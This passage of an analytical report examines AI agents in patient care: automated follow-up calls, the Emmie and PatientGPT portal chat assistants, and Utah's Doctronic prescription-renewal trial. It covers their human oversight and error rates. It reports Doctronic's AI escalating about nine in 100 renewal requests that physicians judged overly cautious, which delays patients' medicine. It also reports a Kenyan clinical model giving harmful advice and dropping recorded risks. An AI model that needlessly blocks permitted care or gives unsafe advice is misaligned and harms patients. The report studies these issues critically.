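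Other uses are closer to routine outreach. Hippocratic AI reports a program for 5,590 older adults in 18 states whose kidney specialists monitor them at home. After one welcome call from the agent, the share of calls that patients completed rose from 46.2% to 62.4%. In a campaign for colorectal cancer screening, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to a stool test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. These results are useful for a health system that struggles to reach people, but they measure whether patients take part and provide little evidence of whether the agent recognizes someone who is getting worse.

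DigitalHealth.London's *Implementing Automated AI-driven Dora Phone Calls to Patients* describes a project to use Dora before as well as after cataract surgery. About 5% of patients on the surgical lists involved were missing their operations, and reminder calls could reduce that with little clinical risk.

It is hard to say how widely automated clinical calls are used. Hippocratic AI's count of 10 million calls suggests wide use, but executives told Becker's that most of their agents do administrative work. Both could be true, because a few large outreach campaigns can produce many calls even if few hospitals trust an agent to assess symptoms.

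### Supervising what the patient has already heard

A nurse can delete a dangerous sentence from a draft, but if an agent says it on a phone call, the nurse has to contact a patient who may already have acted on it. The top level of Ye and colleagues' scale, where an agent queues its actions for sign-off, therefore can't work for live speech.

Hospitals can reduce the risk by choosing which patients to call. The English hospitals offered Dora only after uncomplicated surgery, and only to people who could hold a phone conversation in English. But staff then have to follow up with everyone else. In the earlier Oxford study, about 11% of patients could not take part because of hearing, language or cognitive problems. In routine use, 222 eligible patients didn't answer the phone. Staff checked these patients' notes and discharged most of them, so nobody heard about any symptoms they had.

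The agent needs a rule for handing a call over to a clinician, and how soon the clinician should respond depends on the patient's condition. With Dora, a clinician phones flagged patients within 48 hours, and patients with urgent problems can call the eye emergency department themselves. Waiting up to 48 hours is reasonable for mild redness three weeks after surgery, but would be much too long for a patient with heart failure who says they can't breathe lying down.

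At both English hospitals, a clinician reads Dora's report before discharging the patient. This catches a poor decision based on correct facts, but it can't catch a misheard answer. For the two Dutch patients with floaters, the report would have listed none, and only someone who listened to the recording would have noticed the error. During Higham and colleagues' study, Ufonia's staff checked at least 10% of calls. At that rate, a misheard answer in an ordinary call could have a nine in ten chance of going unnoticed.

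Hippocratic AI uses language models to score every call, so none goes unchecked. But because these models were trained on clinicians' ratings, they may miss the same things clinicians do.

Human reviewers can also make a call less safe. One patient in England told Dora that their eye was white and painless and their vision was good, but asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call. A quality reviewer at Ufonia changed the result to "no concerns", and the patient later went to the hospital with new symptoms caused by a piece of lens left in the eye. Ufonia has since changed its reviewers' training and is adding automated checks. A simpler safeguard would be to let reviewers add warnings but remove one only after a clinician has listened to the call.

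## Chat assistants that answer health questions from the patient's record

Unlike Dora and Polaris, which phone patients with a list of questions, a chat assistant in the patient portal answers questions from patients at any hour and on almost any health subject. Two such assistants reached US patients in March 2026. Epic's Ask Emmie went live first at Sutter Health in California, and Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched PatientGPT with K Health, a clinical AI company. Both draw on the patient's medical record and answer immediately. They differ most in who can find out afterwards what they told the patient.

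### What each assistant reads and does

The table is based on Sutter Health's *Emmie*, a page of answers for patients, and on the launch announcement by Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026).

| | Ask Emmie at Sutter | PatientGPT at Hartford |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | What the patient can see in Sutter's portal, including notes, results and messages, but nothing from other health systems | The patient's medical record at Hartford |
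| Answers | General health questions and questions about the chart | Health questions, lab results and possible medication interactions |
| Can do next | Suggest an appointment, but not book one or message the care team | Connect the patient to a virtual visit, help book one in person, write a summary to paste into a message |
| Escalates | By telling the patient to contact the care team | To a clinician if "ambiguity or risk persists" or the patient asks |
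| Who can see the chat | The patient, but not their provider | The patient, and clinicians in summary form |

Both health systems say their assistant doesn't diagnose. Sutter adds that Emmie gives no personalized medical advice, but it isn't clear what counts as such advice. In the Miami Herald's *Hospitals Are Deploying AI Chatbots. Doctors Are Divided*, Sutter's chief digital officer promises patients "answers specific to them and their health". If a patient asks whether a slightly high potassium result matters, a general answer would explain what potassium does. An answer based on the chart might add that one of the patient's medicines raises potassium. That answer is more useful, but many people would call it personal medical advice.

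Emmie's abilities also depend on where a patient uses it. Trevor Berceau, a research and development director at Epic, gives the example of a father who asks about his son's pink eye. According to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, Emmie can then put him in the queue for a virtual visit. Sutter's Emmie can't schedule anything. Sutter has a separate Emmie for bills, which can take payments and set up payment plans, but it refers medical questions to the main Emmie. So at Sutter, the assistant that handles symptoms can't change anything in the portal. This limits the harm from wrong actions, but a wrong answer could still harm a patient.

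PatientGPT goes further and can arrange care. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* describes a patient who asks about the side effects of a new medicine. PatientGPT can work out which effects are normal and book an appointment in case the dose needs adjusting. It can also send patients to Hartford HealthCare's online clinic, which the health system says offers same-day visits around the clock. Allon Bloch, K Health's chief executive, says the wait can be as short as 15 minutes, depending on demand.

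The launch announcement says that PatientGPT does not "operate autonomously", but TechTarget says that it answers medical questions autonomously. Hartford may mean that the software can't treat anyone without a clinician. However, Hartford also advertises answers in real time, which leaves a clinician little chance to approve each one. A patient who reads that a side effect is normal may act on that answer alone.

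### Who can see the conversation now

When Epic released Ask Emmie, Berceau said care teams had no access to the transcripts. He described a balance between openness and privacy, because showing chats to clinicians could lead to better conversations at appointments but could also stop patients from asking. A quarter of patients prefer to ask a chatbot about embarrassing symptoms, according to survey data from the booking company Zocdoc that TechTarget cites.

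In late November 2026, Sutter still told patients that their provider won't see Emmie's chat logs and that the logs are not part of their legal medical record. Patients can rate Emmie with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Sutter says that someone reviews this feedback to improve the tool. Sutter tells patients to follow up with their care team about health concerns.

Some physicians now receive a list of topics drawn from a different kind of Emmie conversation. In August 2026, Epic presented Ergo Visit, a redesigned office visit that was live at Ochsner Health and with five other physicians. Emmie talks with the patient before the visit, then works with Art, Epic's assistant for clinicians, to prepare the list, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The physician gets this list rather than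 the chat itself. Ergo Visit also doesn't help a patient who asks Emmie about a symptom but has no appointment.

Hartford gave clinicians access to summaries from the start. In August, HealthTech reported that all conversations can be shared with the care team and that a second AI agent reviews them for quality and safety. This agent checks whether PatientGPT escalated the case to the right place and can send a conversation to a clinician. The launch announcement already mentioned review agents, so the basic design seems unchanged.

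The amount of human review may have changed, however. Hartford promised oversight by licensed providers during the limited test phase. In May, the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) counted nearly 400 conversations, and a few clinicians could have read them all. But Hartford plans to invite more than a million adults by the end of 2026. If 5% of them had one conversation a month and each took two minutes to read, Hartford would need more than ten full-time reviewers. The second AI agent will probably do most of the checking.

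Even a primary care physician who can access chat summaries is unlikely to open them when their inbox is full and nobody has marked the chats as urgent.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of either live assistant as of late 2026. Health systems report results for Emmie, such as 73% fewer billing messages at Community Health Network, but these concern logistics, not the quality of its health answers.

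The closest peer-reviewed evidence is *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026), a UC San Diego study of a pre-release version of Epic's assistant. In July and August 2025, volunteers used a test version of MyChart to ask about their own test results, and a version of GPT-4.1 answered. Of the 211 people who consented, 131 completed the survey. They rated the assistant 81 out of 100 on average on a standard usability scale, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again.

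These are good scores, but they don't measure whether the answers were right. The researchers checked some responses at the beginning, but after that they didn't log the assistant's output or review it systematically. The participants were also unusual, with an average age of 60 and 82% having a college degree. Some of the researchers work for Epic.

One exchange in the study shows what a satisfied patient can miss. A patient whose colonoscopy had found several polyps asked how worried to be. Tai-Seale and colleagues comment that the benign tissue in one polyp was reassuring, but that its size called for continued surveillance. They suggest coaching patients on what to ask. That might help, but a patient who doesn't know that polyp size matters can't be expected to ask about it, so the assistant should probably raise it first.

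In *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026) gave 14 parents of children in intensive care ten-minute sessions with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had information from the child's record. The study was meant to prepare for a randomized trial and is far too small to estimate how often such a chatbot causes harm.

In the other, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients described their problem to AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, before a primary care visit. AMIE ended each conversation with possible diagnoses and next steps, which it presented as topics to raise with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it seemed likely to cause harm or distress, but never needed to.

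The result is encouraging, but the conversations in this preprint were supervised much more closely than those with Emmie or PatientGPT. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people who needed emergency care. A portal open to every adult will attract all three groups. Even for the patients included, zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%.

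Tai-Seale and colleagues describe how Epic tests Emmie in thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients who differ in age and literacy. A second AI system grades the responses, and people periodically audit the grades. Berceau says Epic also monitors and validates Emmie's output daily. The simulated tests are a good way to notice that an update has made the answers worse, but they have the same weakness as the Polaris tests, which also relied on simulated patients.

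Hartford's 400 early conversations are too few to establish how often serious errors occur, either. Even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate could have been as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 in a million conversations. EMARKETER's *Atlantic Health brings PatientGPT into MyChart portal for personalized health guidance* reports that Novant Health and Atlantic Health have also adopted the tool, so its use is spreading before better data are available.

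### Whether an assistant tied to the chart is safer than a general chatbot

Health systems defend these assistants by pointing out that patients already use AI for health questions. The share of patients who use AI to find medical information rose from 17% to 29% in two years, according to KFF, a health policy research organization. OpenAI says that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week, which would be around 200 million people.

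Reid Health launched Emmie in May. Its chief information officer, Muhammad Siddiqui, says patients have moved from "Dr. Google" to "Dr. ChatGPT". He argues that free AI tools can sound certain when they are incomplete or wrong, and that health systems should offer a safer option connected to the patient's care (Reid Health, 2026).

The alternative does have risks. *Safety, accuracy, empathic communication, information quality, and readability* reports a test of five general chatbots on questions about a painful bladder condition. Each chatbot gave between 3 and 5 unsafe answers out of 58 (5.2% to 8.6%), some of which could have delayed care for a warning sign. The test covered only one condition, and the differences between the chatbots were not statistically significant.

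It is less clear that access to the chart solves the problem. Berceau says it makes "a pretty big difference" to accuracy and safety, but he gives no numbers. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a language model built into the electronic records of 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024, gives some reason for caution. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, the model also fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's original notes.

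The Kenyan system advised clinicians and used a model from 2024, so its 7.8% can't be used to predict Emmie's error rate. The result does show that a model can work inside a medical record and still give dangerous advice.

Charts are often incomplete, too. Sutter's Emmie can't read records from other health systems, so its answers may not account for a medicine that an outside specialist prescribed. General chatbots such as ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare can now also use a patient's medical records, although they can't book a visit with the patient's own doctor. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers what patients tell Emmie but not what they type into most consumer chatbots. That makes privacy a better argument for the hospital's version, although it doesn't make the answers correct.

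The connection to care is a more convincing advantage. TechTarget cites early data that 42% of people who use an AI chatbot don't follow up with a doctor afterwards. An assistant that offers a visit in the same conversation could plausibly lower that number. This advantage applies more to PatientGPT than to Sutter's Emmie, which can only suggest that the patient make an appointment.

Whether patients end up safer also depends on whom they would have asked otherwise. Let *a* be the share of the assistant's answers that are unsafe, *g* the share for a general chatbot, and *c* the share for the care team, including any harm from waiting for a reply. If a share *s* of the questions would have gone to a general chatbot and the rest to the care team, the assistant makes patients safer only if:

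a < s × g + (1 − s) × c

Suppose that *g* is 6% and *c* is 1%. If every question would otherwise have gone to a general chatbot, the assistant improves safety if fewer than 6% of its answers are unsafe. If half would have gone to the care team, that limit falls to 3.5%. An assistant with 5% unsafe answers would therefore improve safety in the first case and reduce it in the second. Health systems have good evidence that *s* is above zero, but they have not published values for *s* or *a*.

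The formula leaves out people who would otherwise have asked nobody. Bloch says it would be "way worse" if patients without good information avoided doctors because of long waits. He is probably right about some patients. But the assistant appears in the portal that patients use to write to their doctor, and it may attract questions that a nurse would otherwise have read. Chetan Aher, a physician executive at Vanderbilt, thinks that patients who log in to write to their care team want an answer from that team. That is why Vanderbilt's assistant helps them write the message instead of answering it.

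Health systems also gain from keeping patients. The Health Care Blog (2025) compared Emmie with Netflix's recommendations, which never direct viewers to a better film on Hulu. An assistant built for a hospital might likewise never suggest a better or cheaper clinic elsewhere. Hartford has another interest in PatientGPT's success because it owns part of K Health. These interests are a good reason to want an independent evaluation, though they don't make the answers unsafe.

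### One symptom question through both designs

Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told Newsweek that errors will happen and that the important question is "how quickly were these detected and corrected before harm could occur". The two assistants differ most on this point.

Suppose a patient types, "My thighs are still really sore three days after a spin class. Is that normal?" He takes a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, prescribed by a cardiologist at another health system. His urine has turned dark, but he doesn't mention it because he doesn't see the connection. He may have rhabdomyolysis, in which damaged muscle releases substances that can injure the kidneys. The condition needs urgent treatment, and statins can raise the risk of it.

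A good assistant would ask about weakness, dark urine and medicines instead of just replying that soreness often lasts a few days and recommending rest and water. That advice is fine for most people who ask this question, so the failure to ask is easy to overlook. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health assistants that talk to patients, covers this kind of failure in its scoring guide. Graders consider whether the assistant identified gaps in the clinical information before it went ahead.

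At Sutter, Emmie reads the patient's chart, but the chart may not list his statin. If Emmie then wrongly reassures him about his muscle pain, no clinician sees the answer. Epic's simulated conversations might show that Emmie often mishandles muscle pain, but they can't identify this patient. He could press thumbs-down, but he has no reason to because the answer reassured him. A clinician would probably learn of the problem only when he got worse and sought help. The clinician couldn't open the chat and would have to rely on the patient's memory of it.

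The version of Emmie in Epic's pink-eye example would also let him join the queue for a virtual visit, where a clinician might ask the missing questions. But an assistant that has just called the soreness normal is unlikely to offer him a visit.

At Hartford, PatientGPT might do better at the start. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, says it asks follow-up questions to find symptoms that patients don't realize are critical. If it fails to ask about dark urine, the review agent could detect the omission and send the conversation to a clinician, who could phone the patient that day. Hartford's published descriptions don't specify whether this review happens before or after the patient reads the answer, or how fast a clinician must respond, though a day's delay could matter for this patient.

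The review agent can also miss the problem, since the conversation doesn't mention dark urine and may not mention a statin. The summary is then the last safeguard. A clinician who reads it might think of rhabdomyolysis, but will probably not open it until shortly before the next appointment, which may be months away. The summary could also leave out the detail that would have raised suspicion, such as how severe the pain was.

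If he books a virtual visit, a clinician can ask about his urine and his medicines. K Health's software also handles the intake for Hartford's online clinic, and Bloch says it saves doctors from reading the record themselves. A rushed clinician might therefore start from a summary that already describes the problem as sore muscles after exercise.

Hartford's design gives staff more chances to notice a wrong answer and a record they can use to find out what happened. Sutter's design protects privacy better but relies heavily on the answer being right the first time. Clinicians at Sutter could read a sample of chats with the patients' names removed, to at least estimate the error rate. That would not help the man with sore thighs unless Sutter could also identify and contact patients whose chats looked dangerous.

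### Epic's plans for custom agents and routine visits

Epic plans to let health systems build their own agents with Agent Factory, a tool it previewed in March 2026 and says will be widely available in 2027. Staff assemble an agent in a visual editor, without writing code, and can give it local policies and reference material, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026). They can also adapt Epic's existing assistants. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, gave the example of adding a visitor guide to Emmie so that it can tell patients where to park.

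The first agents are mostly administrative. ECU Health in North Carolina built one that summarizes requests to transfer patients, which Epic says saves an estimated 20 hours a week. But the tool used to build it could presumably also give Emmie a hospital's own rules on when a fever needs a visit. Epic's tests of the standard Emmie would not cover those rules, so the hospital would have to test them itself. Small hospitals may find this difficult. Reid, for example, chose Emmie partly because it lacked the staff and money for a custom system. Epic also wants health systems to share their agents, which would spread mistakes as well as good work.

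In October 2026, Epic added Connectors, which let Emmie and custom agents look up information and carry out tasks in other companies' apps (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). An agent's mistake could then take effect in software the hospital doesn't run. To reverse it, staff would need to know which app the agent used and what it changed there.

Epic is also exploring AI agents for routine visits, to help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). If the agent is to conduct the visit itself, this would go further than Ergo Visit, where a physician still sees the patient. At the August meeting, Faulkner said people must stay involved in planning care. Carl Dvorak, president of Epic International, urged health systems to move faster and "not find another reason to wait",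 because patients are already turning to AI elsewhere.

Even a routine visit can end with a new prescription, a changed dose or an order for tests. An agent that handled a visit alone would need permission to change treatment, which neither Ask Emmie nor PatientGPT has.

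## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI from Doctronic, a New York startup, renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. The trial is limited to renewals and takes place in the state's regulatory sandbox, which relaxes certain rules for supervised trials of new products. At first a physician approves every renewal. The plan is to loosen that supervision in stages if the AI does well.

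Doctronic sells this service directly to consumers, and no health system runs it. Patients use Doctronic's website, which also offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with physicians. The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though its title calls it a draft. It doesn't require Doctronic to tell the original prescriber about a renewal, so a doctor who planned to stop a medicine at the next visit might not know that the patient has just received three more months of it.

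### How Doctronic handles a request

The agreement sets out these steps:

1. **Identity check.** The patient creates an account and proves who they are through an outside company, such as CLEAR or ID.me.
2. **Prescription check.** The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the patient's.
3. **Prescription history.** Doctronic queries Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
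4. **Interview.** The AI asks what the medicine is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. **Decision.** The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a human at any point.

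The interview has an advantage over a portal message. The patient who asked for more lisinopril and mentioned dizziness in passing would get a direct question about side effects. But a patient who doesn't connect the dizziness to the pill may still answer no, and the AI can't measure their blood pressure.

### Which medicines the AI may renew

The AI can't start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, a category that includes opioids and most ADHD stimulants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the drug list also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

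The list is still broad. It originally had 192 entries, ranging from vitamin E and melatonin to antidepressants, birth control, diabetes tablets and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence and is used in some headache pills. Clinicians had vetted the list before launch, so the removals suggest that a single review was not enough.

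### How supervision falls in three phases

| Phase | Patients, in the signed agreement | When a physician reviews the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Before the renewal reaches the pharmacy, in every case |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, physicians also analyze the escalated cases every quarter. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead reports that the company samples 10% of cases as early as phase two, which would mean roughly 100 reviews instead of 1,000, but the agreement is the better authority. The agreement doesn't set a deadline for the phase two reviews, although the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP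 Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes them as happening soon after the AI issues the prescription.

Accounts of the first threshold also differ. The signed agreement sets it at 250 patients in total, but in January 2026 Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics (2026) both reported 250 renewals in each drug class. According to the office's FAQ, the contract was changed so that each medication group now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The FAQ doesn't date the change. Medical Economics attributed the per-class rule to Doctronic, which may have adopted it before the contract required it.

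The new rule is much stricter. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so if the rule's groups match these classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of about 250. But the cardiovascular class has more than 40 medicines, so common ones such as atorvastatin could make up most of its 250 prescriptions, and physicians could see very few renewals of rarer drugs.

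The new rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

A more serious weakness is that the signed agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no minimum scores. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which runs the state's second renewal pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physician agreement with Legion's AI must exceed 98% in the first 250 requests and 99% in the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

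### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work.

Press accounts give both 91% and 97% as the rate at which physicians agreed with the recommended renewals. The first physician to review each case considered 91% of the renewals appropriate. For the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal.

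For every 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

- The AI recommended 72 renewals. The first physician approved about 65 or 66 of them, the second approved another four, and neither approved the remaining two.
- The AI escalated 28 requests. Physicians agreed with about 19 of these escalations and considered the other nine overly cautious.

The 97% figure is higher than the 91% partly because of how it was calculated. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the score but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first ones approved, they might have questioned some of those. The 91% is therefore the better guide to how often a single reviewer would have let the AI's decision stand. Both figures would fall short of the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, if the state measures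 agreement the same way in each case.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical licensing board, defends the result by reporting that physician reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair point, but it also shows a problem with Legion's target. If two careful physicians agree only nine times in ten, an AI can reach 98% only if the cases are unusually easy or the reviewers defer to it.

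The nine unnecessary escalations per 100 requests may also delay those patients' medicine. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state welcomed the caution and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests.

Doctronic has a financial reason to escalate fewer requests to physicians. It charges $4 per renewal, but Medical Economics reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician, which Doctronic normally sells for $39. The office claims in its FAQ that its agreements leave a company nothing to gain by escalating less, but that is hard to reconcile with these prices.

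### What the results can't show about rare harm

All of these percentages measure how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the AI. The physicians relied on information the AI had gathered, so if it never asked about a recent hospital stay, they might approve the renewal for the same reason it did. Automation bias could raise the agreement rate further.

Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. A rate of agreement with doctors can't support that claim. The company's earlier study also measured only agreement, finding that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

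Serious harm from a renewal is probably rare, so a small trial is unlikely to detect it. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small and doesn't give the number of cases. The 3/n limit that applied to Polaris's simulated calls gives these figures for renewals:

| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest plausible rate of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
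| 2,250 | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even these limits are too optimistic for phase one, because a physician could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. A clean record in that phase would reflect the work of both the AI and the physician. A better measure of the AI alone is how dangerous its recommendations would have been without physician review. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. This is reassuring, although Doctronic did the rating itself and the cases came from only two monthly reports.

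The same update reports no serious safety incidents, but the agreement requires Doctronic to report only the bad outcomes it becomes aware of. A patient who faints because of low blood pressure will go to an emergency department or their own doctor, and neither has an obvious reason to contact Doctronic. A third-party security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office concluded that safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

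The office also says it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories. It plans to measure most benefits in later phases. Supporters cite estimates that about 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, but faster renewals help only some people who stop taking their medicines, since others stop for reasons such as cost and side effects.

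### The medical board's call for suspension

In a letter dated April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial to stop. It argued that every refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" because someone has to consider the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this reassessment, the board warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It also objected that it had heard about the agreement only after the system went live.

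The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office replied that a physician still approved every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI had to make the same checks the board had listed. They also complained that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter had acted outside a public meeting.

The state's main argument is sound for phase one, but the board objected to renewals without a physician, which are the purpose of phases two and three. The state's reply only postponed that dispute.

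The refill process the board describes is also more demanding than ordinary practice. The office's memo describes clinics where a covering clinician approves refill requests from a queue, paying little attention to recent test results. Utah pharmacists can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. So it is fairer to compare AI renewal with a hurried clinician's approval, or with a patient running out of pills, than with an ideal review. But an emergency refill covers only a short gap, and the pharmacist may know the patient.

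The board has the better case on consultation. In its own proposal, Doctronic described the trial as a chance for the board to learn and promised to share the results with it. The parties signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the public announcement on January 6, 2026, leaving ample time to tell the board, which licenses Utah's physicians. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

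### Whether the AI needs the patient's full record

Surescripts can tell Doctronic which prescriptions a patient has had. It can't reliably supply blood pressure readings, kidney tests, new diagnoses or a note from last month in which a cardiologist decided to stop the drug. The office's memo of May 6, 2026 compares three ways of dealing with this gap:

- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew only if it retrieved the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth visit.
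- **Encourage it.** Doctronic would have to recommend retrieving the record or booking a free visit, but patients could refuse both and give a reason.
- **Change nothing.** The trial would continue under its existing terms.

The office recommended encouragement rather than a strict requirement, which it argued would shut out people without a regular doctor. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This overstates the effect of a requirement, which would exclude only patients without a record who refused the free visit or couldn't attend it.

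The office also argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most, but its own examples weaken that argument. In its memo, the office mentioned kidney tests for patients on metformin and discussed the value of thyroid tests, yet both metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, are on the list. It also proposed that Doctronic have recent blood results on file for patients who take chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The office acknowledged that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which is what this trial covers.

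The reviewing physicians' doubts support the same conclusion. When they hesitated over a renewal, they wanted more information, sometimes lab results, and a full record could have supplied some of it. If the 9% rate held in phase two, physicians would have such doubts about 90 of every 1,000 renewals they reviewed, after the AI had already sent the prescriptions.

The trial could test how much the AI's decisions depend on a patient's record. For patients who agree to share their records, Doctronic could have the AI decide once without the record and once with it, then count how many decisions change. If almost none change, the board's concern would be much weaker. Patients who share their records may differ from those who refuse, but the comparison would still be better evidence than either side has now.

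The memo also proposes tighter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban, for instance, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent neurological decline and planned surgery, and a yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. Patients on blood thinners would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The state's presentation later listed "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to the trial but gave no details.

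### The AMA and the FDA

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, objects to removing physicians from the decision. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and physicians. Physicians still have input in phase one, but the trial is designed to test renewals without it. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

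Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, raises a more specific objection in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. When a patient mentions a headache or a rash at a renewal visit, a clinician has to work out whether the medicine caused it. Doctronic's interview may well get a patient to mention a headache, but it is harder for the AI to recognize when the headache matters.

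The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stayed out of the trial. In January it took no position and called the matter outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled it did not plan to intervene. This leaves most of the supervision to a small state office whose duties also include fostering innovation.

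### Where the trial stands in late 2026

In August 2026, Doctronic was still in phase one, with a physician approving each renewal, although some early headlines had described an AI that renewed prescriptions without human oversight. Its first one-year term ran to October. Phase one is the last confirmed stage, because in late October the office's FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision and announced neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

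The office has also begun an independent review to check the results Doctronic's physicians reported, but the FAQ contains no findings from it. The review's findings should carry more weight than the 91% if the reviewers judge cases before seeing the AI's decision.

Utah approved further trials without waiting for that review. It announced three on October 5, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, much as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic floor exercise plans. Nolla Health will treat mild to moderate acne, so its AI can recommend a new medicine as well as continue an old one. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that clinicians will supervise all three closely at the start, but that the trials could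 eventually deliver care plans and medicines without human review.

The newer agreements correct some weaknesses of the first. Two physicians must approve every Nolla prescription in the opening stage. To move past that stage, Nolla's AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss none of the warning signs that should stop a prescription. A severe adverse event in these treatment trials also triggers an immediate return to full physician review. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals, which matters because the office was already asking the medical board for help with about 40 of them.

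Two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). A health system already holds its patients' records, so a renewal trial there could avoid much of the dispute over missing information.

Other states may follow Utah. Arizona and Texas have AI sandboxes, and Wyoming was preparing one when Utah launched its trial, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's founders have held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Results from Utah could influence decisions in other states before anyone has tested the trial's later phases.

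### Whether a track record can earn autonomy

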